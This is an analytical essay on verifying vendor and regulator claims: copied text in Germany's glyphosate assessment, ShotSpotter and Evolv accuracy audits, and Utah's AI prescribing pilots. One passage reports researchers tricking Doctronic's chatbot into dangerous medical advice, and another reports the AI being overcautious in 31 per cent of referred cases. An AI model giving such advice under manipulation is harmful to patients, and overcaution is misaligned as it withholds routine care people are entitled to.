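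This is a good argument as far as the science goes. Rewording a correct sentence takes time and may introduce a mistake.

The BfR also argues that critics examined the wrong document. It wrote the German report as a preparatory draft for other authorities, and its president, Andreas Hensel, told a European Parliament committee that administrative rather than academic standards applied. After IARC published its full findings in 2015, the BfR went back to the original studies and wrote an addendum, which it says was the central basis for the European conclusion on cancer. It adds that authorities had assessed more than 450 other substances by the same procedure, and that regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan also saw the original data and reached the same conclusion about glyphosate.

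Copying seems to have been common. In 2018 the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk examined 25 other European assessments and found unattributed text from manufacturers in 15 of them. EFSA told the broadcaster that its task was "to review the manufacturer's self-assessment and not to rewrite everything".

### Telling checked text from unchecked text

Deletions are good evidence that somebody checked, but readers of the finished report cannot see them. In the chapters on published studies, readers could not tell whether an expert had compared a given sentence with the original paper.

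The copied passages confused even experts. In September 2015 the epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser told Germany's parliament that the BfR had obviously falsified the contents of cancer studies. He apparently did not realise that the companies had written the passages he was quoting.

José Tarazona, who ran EFSA's pesticides unit, told the European Parliament in 2017 that every relevant study came with the rapporteur's own comment, but his examples were from the chapters on manufacturers' studies. When a television reporter showed him printouts of the chapter on DNA damage, he could not point to a comment in it. He answered that the authorities' conclusions were in the summary volume and that this volume had no copied text, but Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found that 11.4 per cent of it was copied.

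Marking the copied text would have prevented this confusion, and the rules already called for it. Weber's 2017 *Expert opinion on adherence to the rules of good scientific practice* cites a 2012 European Commission template with instructions for rapporteurs to separate their conclusions on each study from the applicant's. Weber also drafts the missing note, which would have stated that the BfR had reconstructed every evaluation, reached the same results and therefore kept the wording.

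Such a note would make clear who wrote the text, but readers would still have to trust that the BfR had checked it. Better evidence would be a copy of the companies' text showing the BfR's deletions and corrections, or ratings its experts made before seeing the companies' ratings. Either would show how often the BfR and the companies disagreed.

The BfR and the companies gave the same ratings to all 58 published studies. If the BfR's experts had disagreed with the companies about even one rating in twenty, the chance of agreeing on all 58 would have been only about 5 per cent (0.95 to the power of 58). That calculation treats the ratings as 58 separate judgements, which they were not. The top grade, for example, requires a laboratory quality standard that industry tests follow and university research usually does not. The perfect agreement is suspicious, but it does not prove that nobody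 checked.

The German Environment Agency worked on the same dossier as the BfR, under the same law, without copying. It described its method in its own words, set out the companies' view of which studies were reliable, and scored each study itself. Its job was smaller, about 400 pages against the BfR's 1,000, but a record like this would have supported the BfR's defence.

### A tumour count that changed

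The error that is easiest to trace is in a chapter where the BfR disclosed its copying. In 2009 the pesticide company Nufarm tested glyphosate on mice. Malignant lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, appeared in 0 mice given no glyphosate, 1 given a low dose, 2 given a medium dose and 5 given a high dose. The companies reported no tumours related to the treatment. The BfR reproduced this and added its own comment, in italics, that malignant lymphoma had not increased. Its summary volume of December 2013 had listed the four counts, so somebody at the BfR had seen them.

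In March 2015 the BfR revised its comment, describing the increase as weak and not statistically significant. Five months later, in an addendum, it accepted that the increase with dose was significant.

Both verdicts can come from the same four tumour counts. The untreated and high-dose groups had five tumours between them. If the groups are the same size and glyphosate has no effect, all five will fall in one group or the other about 6 per cent of the time, so a comparison of these two groups alone just misses the usual 5 per cent limit for significance. But a pattern across all four groups that rises at least as steeply as 0, 1, 2, 5 will occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

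When the BfR re-analysed the manufacturers' mouse studies, it found eight significant increases in tumours. It had previously missed seven because it relied on the statistics in the study reports. It attributed all eight to chance, which may be right, because researchers who examine many organs in several studies will find some upward trends by luck. The addendum is the best evidence for the BfR's claim that it went back to the data, but it also shows that the BfR's first check was not thorough enough. Clearer labelling would not have revealed the mistake, because the BfR wrote the italic comment itself.

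### The rules adopted afterwards

In a non-binding resolution in January 2019, the European Parliament called on authorities to stop plagiarising and to mark all quotations clearly.

The binding reform was Regulation 2019/1381, which the Commission proposed after more than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate. It has applied since 27 March 2021. Companies must now notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission before the work starts, so they cannot conceal a study with an unfavourable result. EFSA publishes the studies in an application early in its review, except for parts it accepts as confidential, and consults the public on the tests that companies plan for a renewal. If a substance is seriously controversial, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a publicly funded verification study.

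These rules make independent verification much easier, because outsiders can now re-analyse the data instead of relying on an assessor's summary. If the Nufarm counts had been public from the start, any statistician could have run the trend test. However, the regulation mainly concerns studies and does little about who writes the assessment.

The regulation did not cover glyphosate's latest renewal because the companies had applied in December 2019, but they put their files on their own website anyway. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate*, the assessment was about 11,000 pages long, more than twice the usual length, and EFSA published it with a record of the comments and how experts had dealt with them.

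### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden wrote that second assessment in place of Germany. In 2023 EFSA found no critical concerns, and the EU renewed glyphosate's approval until December 2033. The four countries reached the same conclusion as Germany, which is the best reason to think that the copying did not change the outcome. Their assessment was not fully independent, though, because they also started from a dossier that the companies had compiled.

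IARC had relied on limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence of DNA damage. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), like IARC, asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, but its committee decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification. The common explanation for IARC's disagreement with regulators, that EFSA asks instead whether people's actual exposure is dangerous, therefore does not account for ECHA's decision. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Glyphosate ECHA classification* (2022) quotes the toxicologist Peter Clausing, a campaigner against glyphosate, who objected that ECHA's committee had to dismiss tumour findings in five mouse and seven rat studies to reach its decision.

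Regulators had also cited reviews that Monsanto seems to have helped write. In 2017 EFSA and ECHA said that such papers carried little weight and that ghostwriting would not affect their assessment, according to GMWatch's *EU agencies accused of cherry picking evidence in glyphosate assessment*. In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted one of the most influential, a review from 2000 by Gary Williams and two colleagues. Its editor cited company emails disclosed in American lawsuits, which suggested that Monsanto staff had contributed to the text without acknowledgement. Kier had relied on that review for the older studies of DNA damage, and the BfR copied Kier. The retraction does not show that the original experiments were wrong, but it suggests that part of the BfR's chapter came from Monsanto through both Kier and the 2000 review.

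The most serious new evidence against glyphosate is a 2025 study by Italy's Ramazzini Institute. The researchers gave rats glyphosate or one of two weedkillers containing it, from before birth until age two, at doses as low as the daily intake the EU considers safe. They reported several kinds of tumour, including leukaemia.

In its *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (2025), the BfR pointed out that each glyphosate group of 51 males or 51 females had only one or two such tumours, and that the number did not clearly rise with dose. In other laboratories, up to 6 per cent of untreated male rats had developed leukaemia, compared with at most 2 per cent here. The BfR did see signs of a dose effect for the two weedkillers, and it asked for the raw data. These objections are far more useful than the 58 copied ratings because each is specific enough for others to check.

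ECHA's committee concluded on 8 September 2026 that the rat study did not change its 2022 decision (Henderson, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*). Its full reasoning was due within a few months. The agencies had questioned the Ramazzini researchers in December 2025 and published the answers, with some parts removed at the institute's request (EFSA, 2026).

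The Center for Biological Diversity reports in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) that in November 2026 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, a connection the EPA has long denied. The blogger Health Nerd replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) that the analyses contain no new data and give little support for a link.

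Britain has extended its approval of glyphosate to 29 December 2027 while it consults on a draft assessment, according to HSE's *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026). The EPA expects to finish its own updated assessment early in 2027, according to Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026). In August 2026 the EPA published its search of the scientific literature for comment, so that outsiders could point out missing studies before it reached its conclusions.

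## Gunshot detectors and weapons scanners bought by cities and schools

Unlike Germany's risk assessors, who had the original glyphosate studies, a city council deciding whether to buy a gunshot detector usually has only a short police report that repeats much of what the vendor says. ShotSpotter, the best-known detector, is said to be 97 per cent accurate. That figure depends on complaints from the police departments that use it, and officers can seldom tell whether the detector has made an error. Evolv, whose weapons scanners are used in more than 800 American schools, claimed that they could detect all weapons, until a federal regulator took action in 2024.

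### How ShotSpotter identifies a gunshot

SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter Inc., installs microphones high above neighbourhood streets. The sound of a gunshot reaches each one at a slightly different time, and if at least three pick it up, software uses the differences to calculate where the shot came from. An algorithm discards most noises. An employee at the company's review centre listens to the rest, looks at the waveforms and either dismisses each noise or sends the police an alert. The process should take less than a minute, after which officers drive to the location.

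Fireworks and backfiring cars sound much like guns, so gunshot detection depends heavily on human reviewers. In a confidential manual obtained by the AP, the company told them to look for an audio pattern like "a sideways Christmas tree". It defended the manual and said its data proved the value of human review. Reviewers probably catch many mistakes, but measuring how many they miss would require testing them on noises of known origin.

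### Where the 97 per cent comes from

ShotSpotter paid the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to check its accuracy claim. In its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), Edgeworth confirmed an accuracy of 97.69 per cent over 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021. Edgeworth did not test any sensors. It used ShotSpotter's own counts of alerts and errors, and the errors included only those that customers had reported and ShotSpotter had accepted.

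Suppose officers respond to 1,000 gunshot alerts. In 130 cases they find shell casings, a victim or a witness. In the other 870 they find nothing, but in 30 of these they are so sure the noise was something else that they complain, and the company agrees. It records 30 errors in 1,000 alerts, an accuracy of 97 per cent. Nobody knows what caused the remaining 840 alerts, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of them were gunshots, to 97 per cent, if all of them were gunshots that left no trace.

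Officers have little reason to report the 840. Finding no casings does not prove that nobody fired, because the shooter may have picked them up or used a revolver, which does not eject them.

To check whether some customers reported too few errors, Edgeworth removed the tenth of customers that reported the fewest, and the accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this check only compares customers with one another, so it would not reveal the problem if hardly any department reports the alerts it can't explain.

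SoundThinking treats the review as stronger evidence than it is. Its *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* answers its own question about tests for false alerts by citing Edgeworth, which it calls an "independent analytics firm". Edgeworth only counted complaints, and its review was not independent verification as defined earlier, because SoundThinking chose the reviewers, paid them and supplied the data.

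Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) objected that customers' error reports cannot replace rigorous testing, and that the company had never reported its error rates under realistic conditions. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, reaches a similar conclusion. A city could run a basic test itself by firing guns and setting off fireworks at recorded times and places, then counting the missed shots and false alerts.

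### Auditors in Chicago and New York

The Chicago Office of Inspector General published the first large official count of ShotSpotter alert outcomes in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covered all 50,176 alerts that officers responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes involved evidence of a gun crime (10.9 per cent of recorded outcomes and 9.1 per cent of all alerts).

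In one city, police recorded more than 37,000 outcomes without evidence of a gun crime over 17 months. By Edgeworth's figures, the company had accepted only about 2,400 false alarms from all its customers in three years.

The inspector general concluded that responses to alerts "rarely produce documented evidence of a gun-related crime". The office also complained that poor police records were obstructing meaningful analysis of whether the system worked, according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*. Its report came out five days after the original contract had been due to end, but the city had already extended the contract by two years.

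New York's police department had paid the company $45.4 million by June 2023. The NYC Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, examined eight months of alerts in the *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024. Police had confirmed a shooting for 20 per cent of alerts in July 2022, 17 per cent in September 2022, and between 8 and 13 per cent in each month from January to June 2023. The auditors chose some of these months deliberately, so the sample was not random.

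In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings, judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. They spent about 427 hours investigating the alerts they did not confirm. The 47 unfounded alerts alone were 5 per cent of the total, ten times the 0.5 per cent false-positive rate the company advertises.

Even so, ShotSpotter usually met the target in its contract. The NYPD calculated its score by dividing the number of alerts by the sum of alerts and missed shootings, so a false alarm raised the score. In June 2022 the company sent 133 alerts for Manhattan and missed 21 shootings, which gave 133 ÷ 154, or 86 per cent, against a target of 90. Another 56 alerts, even if fireworks had set off every one, would have brought the score up to the target (189 ÷ 210). The auditors did not accuse the company of padding its alerts, but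 doing so would have helped it meet the target.

The auditors had picked July 2022 for its low contract score, but it had the highest share of confirmed shootings of the eight months. In its reply, SoundThinking (2024) called the system "incredibly accurate" and pointed out that New York held it to a 90 per cent standard, stricter than any other customer's, with financial penalties. But the company pays those penalties only for shootings the system misses.

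### What the alerts are good for

The NYPD disputes that confirmed shootings are a fair measure, because detectives may find evidence after the first officers have left, though it does not record how often this happens. It argues that the main benefit is speed. The auditors found that officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, against 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Public data had suggested a gap of five minutes, rather than 1 minute 38 seconds, because it included calls about other crimes. The police reasonably replied that a witness may wait minutes before calling, but neither side could measure that delay.

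The audit also has some good evidence for the system. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings that police confirmed in June 2023. Police might never have heard of some of those 33 without an alert.

A low confirmation rate is also hard to judge without the same rate for 911 calls, which the New York auditors did not give. Pittsburgh's city controller compared the two in *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) and reported that alerts were about as productive as 911 calls and brought officers much faster. SoundThinking lists the controller's work among the research in its favour on its page *Gunshot Detection Technology*. Unlike Edgeworth's review, the controller's report is the work of a public auditor, and it is probably the best official support that ShotSpotter has.

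The evidence that gunshot detection reduces crime is much weaker. Chicago's inspector general cited a study of St Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 per cent but crime did not fall significantly. Another study, of 68 large counties from 1999 to 2016, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that a review published that year also found no consistent reduction in crime.

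Residents may also call the police less once they know about the sensors. In Pittsburgh, 911 calls fell by half after 2014. In Detroit they fell by 42 per cent but began rising again the following year, according to a policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026). The brief plausibly treats the fall as a sign that people had stopped reporting gunfire. It also says that 89 per cent of alerts in Chicago resulted in no gun-related crime, but the police records behind that figure show only that officers documented none. The brief in effect counts unexplained alerts as wrong, although the company counts them as correct.

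### What police departments told councils

The accuracy figure sometimes comes up in council debates. When Oakland's council voted to keep the system in 2024, the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland council agrees to keep gunshot-detection system* (2024) gave the city's rate for the previous year as 99 per cent. But police reports to councils in three other Californian cities left out the 97 per cent figure and presented the product's benefits as established facts.

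Pasadena's police wrote in the city's *Authorization to Enter into a Purchase Order Contract with ShotSpotter* (2021) that "the system has proven to deter shootings in other cities", but named no city or study. The St Louis and 68-county studies had already been published, and Chicago's inspector general had reported a month earlier.

Fresno's report made equally confident claims. *Second Amendment to Agreement with SoundThinking, Inc* (Landon, 2024), the deputy police chief's request to the council for $3.1 million, stated that "lives were saved" and that gun violence had fallen, but gave no numbers. The council approved the request on its consent calendar, a list of routine items that members normally pass together without debate.

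In the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), the police told the council that, as a national average, only 12 per cent of people in urban areas call the police when they hear gunshots. This closely matches an estimate for one city, Washington, DC, which researchers had made using ShotSpotter's own data. If many of the ShotSpotter alerts in that data were false alarms, people report more than 12 per cent of real gunfire. Edgeworth opens its review with the same estimate, saying that 88 per cent of gunshot incidents go unreported.

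The police then listed 4,136 alerts from 2020 to 2024 among the technology's achievements, of which 607 came with a call from the public. They apparently counted the other 3,529 as shootings that nobody had reported. Some surely were, but an alert set off by a firework would look the same in this table. The police gave no count of casings, victims or arrests, which would have helped the council tell shootings from false alerts.

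After the audit, the NYPD still wrote that the system "enhances both public and officer safety" in *ShotSpotter* (2026), a policy document required by a city surveillance law. The document contains no accuracy data.

### How cities buy without testing

Vendors often begin with a cheap trial. In Lancaster, California, SoundThinking proposed six free months, then $140,000 for the next six and $280,000 a year after that, according to Our Weekly's *Pilot program for 'ShotSpotter' platform* (2024). A trial can be a good way to check a claim if the city decides beforehand what result would end it. Sacramento's council authorised one year in 2015 to test the system's effectiveness, expanded the system in 2016 and 2017, and now has a contract until 2030. Pasadena called its first three-year subscription a pilot, and the council renewed it by seven votes to one in January 2025. Pasadena Now (2025)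 reported that Rick Cole, who voted against renewal, complained that the staff report lacked data such as comparative response times.

Grants make the first purchase even easier. A grant paid for sensors along Fresno's new bus routes, and the school district bought coverage for its campuses. In November 2020 the school board voted not to renew, and the bus grant ran out three months later. SoundThinking left the sensors on while it negotiated with the city, which then took over the cost of the whole area. By then the council was deciding whether to remove something residents already had, which is harder than declining to buy it. Sacramento is paying part of its current bill with $491,879 from the US Department of Justice.

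Many of these contracts also avoid competitive bidding. Chicago signed its $33 million contract in 2018 under a rule that let it reuse the terms of one that Louisville, Kentucky, had awarded after a public competition, instead of running its own. Chicago became the company's largest customer by relying on another city's choice, much as British certifiers had approved insulation by citing one another's certificates. Lancaster's police chief likewise told his council that agencies across the country used the system.

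Pasadena exempted its purchase from competition in 2021 partly because staff knew of no other vendor, although Phoenix had bought a rival's sensors the year before. Sacramento looked for alternatives in 2025 and found one comparable system. It preferred ShotSpotter because human reviewers check every alert, and the council's staff recommended suspending the bidding rules.

The contracts give cities little help in checking the product. In Sacramento's agreement, which is the company's standard form, SoundThinking declines to warrant that the system will prevent crime, injury or death, or detect every shot. The company does not guarantee what Pasadena's police described as proven. It also owns the alert data. The city may share the data with other police forces, victim-support groups and local violence-prevention groups, but university researchers are not on that list.

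New York's contract for gunshot detectors did not measure how many alerts were confirmed as shootings. When the comptroller's auditors urged the NYPD to evaluate the system before renewing the contract, which had almost six months left, the department answered that "it is not feasible to conduct an evaluation" in time.

### Renewals after the audits

The comptroller could not block New York's ShotSpotter renewal over poor results, because his office must register city contracts unless it has procedural grounds to refuse. It sent the renewal back in February 2025 because the company had added an extra year that the city's rules did not allow (NYC Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million.

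Detroit's city council voted five to four on 30 June 2026 to extend its ShotSpotter contract, its third approval of the system in a row by that margin, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate*. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the sensors were still on in August after the contract had expired, and the city was in new talks with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*).

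Chicago ended its ShotSpotter service in 2024. On 18 November 2026, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

Phoenix's council voted eight to one on 2 December to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, the rival system. The city's police told Buchanan that an internal evaluation found that response times had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas with sensors. University researchers had found "preliminary support" for the system in 2021 and called for a more rigorous study. Gabriel Lopez, a police commander, said that crime had dropped in the areas with sensors, but that too many other things had changed for him to credit them. The report to Fresno's council included no such caveat.

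### Evolv and the promise to find every weapon

Evolv Express is a pair of posts that visitors walk between without stopping or emptying their pockets. The posts create a weak magnetic field, and software is used to assess whether an object is likely to be a weapon from how it disturbs the field. Evolv sold the system to schools, stadiums and other venues. The company claimed that the scanners could detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and cut staffing costs by 70 per cent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

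A school can easily notice a scanner's false alarms, because when the scanner stops a pupil for a laptop, the guard opens the bag and finds the laptop. The school won't notice a missed knife unless somebody uses it or finds it later. ShotSpotter's customers have the opposite difficulty, since police usually learn about a missed shooting when there is a victim but can rarely prove that an alert was false. Customers' reports are therefore a poor guide to how often scanners miss weapons or ShotSpotter sends false alerts.

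In a 2022 school stabbing, the attacker used a seven-inch knife that Evolv's scanners had missed, which disproved any claim that they detect all weapons. The following year Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting. According to Government Technology, the company warned that the scanners would still miss some knives, would set off more false alarms and might need extra staff. Better detection could therefore reduce the savings schools had been promised.

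New York tried Evolv's weapons scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. The company's chief executive, Peter George, had already said that subways were "not a good use case" because of interference from the railway. The trial produced more than 100 false alerts and found no guns in nearly 3,000 searches, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims*. That is at least one false alert for every 30 searches, a serious problem at a busy station. The trial gave little evidence of how well the scanners detect guns, because perhaps nobody searched was carrying one. To find out how many guns they miss, the city would have had to send testers through with guns.

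### The federal action and what schools did next

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners and announced a proposed settlement. The resulting order bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about weapons detection, false alarms, staffing costs and test results. It also required the company to let schools cancel contracts, generally multi-year ones, that they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported the settlement but disagreed with part of the case (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the FTC's allegations.

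The remedy came after the schools had bought the scanners. It did not give stadiums or hospitals the right to cancel, and it gave no school a measured detection rate to replace the claims.

Many customers stayed with Evolv after the FTC action. Schools and venues, including Disney and stadiums used by the National Football League, said they were satisfied and that the scanners had found weapons, according to NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*. Rachel Greenstadt, a computer science professor, said in the same piece that the gains were real but "there's still a big gap between the promises and the reality". In Utah, some schools reported problems with the scanners, while others saw them as a deterrent (KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*).

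A scanner that catches most guns can help a school that would otherwise search nobody, and a pupil who expects a scan may leave a knife at home. But to tell whether they had bought the better protection that Evolv advertised, the schools would need to know how many weapons got through and how the scanners compared with ordinary metal detectors.

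## Utah's approval of AI prescribing

Unlike the cities that tried gunshot detectors, Utah wrote a testing plan into its first agreement on AI prescribing. In January 2026 the state began letting the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions. Doctors approve every renewal at first, and will check fewer if the system does well. In October Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne under a similar plan. Doctronic's own doctors produced the results published so far, and the accuracy figure the company offered before approval came from a different medical task.

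### How Utah sets rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the Department of Commerce. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, which Utah Code (2024) defines as permission to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" it. A company must submit a detailed plan for deployment and safety, and outside clinicians review medical proposals. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office can end an agreement at any time.

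Doctronic needed an agreement because only licensed people may prescribe. The division promised not to enforce that law when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal, and it relaxed some rules on remote care. It also promised not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. Patients can still sue, and privacy law still applies. The office says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

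The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, but it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) says that the state is not endorsing or approving Doctronic's AI, and bars the company from advertising the agreement without permission. But the state's own announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), says that the AI "allows patients to safely renew and manage prescriptions in minutes". The state therefore endorsed a safety claim despite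 the agreement's disclaimer, and did so before the pilot had produced any results.

### Where 99.2 per cent came from

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan "aligned" in 99.2 per cent (496). Two of the study's eight authors, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, founded Doctronic. The state's announcement left out the 99.2 per cent figure, but Deseret News (2026) reported it the same day as the company's claim, rounded to 99 per cent.

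The study is weak evidence about renewals. A patient with a new sore throat needs a diagnosis and perhaps a short treatment. A renewal requires judging whether a drug the patient has taken for years still suits her, which may depend on her kidney function or on what another doctor has since prescribed. The study also measured agreement with a clinician, who could be wrong.

The two percentages also suggest that matching the clinician's treatment was fairly easy. The AI and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis in roughly 95 cases, but about the treatment in only four. This is plausible, because several minor illnesses call for the same advice, but it means that the 99.2 per cent figure is little evidence of how the AI handles a difficult choice between drugs.

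### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from actual renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those requests. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate.

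The 97 per cent figure is flattering because the second doctor apparently saw only the cases the first had questioned, and would probably have had doubts about some of the approved cases too. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a fairer standard than perfection, but Doctronic's doctors may share the company's view of what counts as routine.

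Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Oskowitz said that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But the doctors' results would then apply to an older version, much as Kingspan's fire test applied to a foam it had stopped making. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law and a member of the office's advisory group, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards but warned that vendors can change a tool substantially after a buyer has accepted it.

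In March 2026, security researchers announced that they had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories, tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They said that flaws remained after they had warned the company, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Utah's renewal service has some safeguards that the chatbot lacks, so the researchers were not testing quite the same product.

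Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that an outside test had found "potential vulnerabilities" when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. It judged harm to typical users unlikely, which is reasonable, since most people renewing blood-pressure pills have no reason to trick the AI. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

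### Objections from doctors

Doctronic had proposed to share its results with the state's medical board, but the board learned of the agreement only after the service was live. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

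The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. But ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the programme's five overseers were AI specialists and none was a doctor. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

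One concern was that the AI does not see a patient's full medical record. It checks a national database of prescriptions and asks the patient questions. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records rather than require them to. Pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions without full records, and requiring them would shut out patients who have no regular doctor.

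The office also repeated the reassuring claim that Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs excluded those needing routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memo, it contradicted that claim by proposing to require recent laboratory results for four drugs on the list, three that prevent blood clots and one for high blood pressure.

The board's objections led to changes. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised particular drugs, and the office removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that had stayed on the list through the pre-launch review. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and the office wanted the cap lifted for renewals.

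### What a clean sample of 100 can show

Nolla's AI examines new patients, which is riskier than renewing a doctor's existing prescription. The office has limited it to adults whose acne is not severe and to topical treatments such as tretinoin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

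Suppose that the doctors find no serious error among the first 100 patients. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰:

- At a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.
- At 3 per cent, it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

A clean run is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent, but it cannot rule out a rate of 1 or 2 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives roughly the upper limit. The table applies this to Nolla's stages and to Doctronic's original ones, in which doctors would review 250 patients before prescriptions were issued and the next 1,000 afterwards.

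| Patients reviewed without a serious error | Stage | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, approval before issue | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic, approval before issue | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla, end of review afterwards | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, end of review afterwards | 0.24% |

These limits assume that the doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit after 100 patients is about 6 per cent. They may well miss some, because a patient who does not know she is pregnant will not tell the AI, and a doctor reading the AI's notes will not know either.

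Whether 3 per cent is acceptable depends on the drug. A wrong acne cream usually causes irritation or wasted time, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Doctronic's first plan handled this badly because it spread 250 patients over about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. A clean record could have come mostly from antihistamines and cholesterol pills. The office later set a much better test, requiring 250 filled prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group could move to the next phase.

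Sampling prescriptions later on works best against faults that persist. Suppose a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of which contains a serious error, and doctors check 100 at random each week. They will take ten weeks on average to find the first error, and by then about ten patients will have received a bad prescription. But if they find no errors in a year, they will have checked 5,200 cases, enough to show that the error rate is probably below 0.06 per cent, which a trial of 100 patients could not show.

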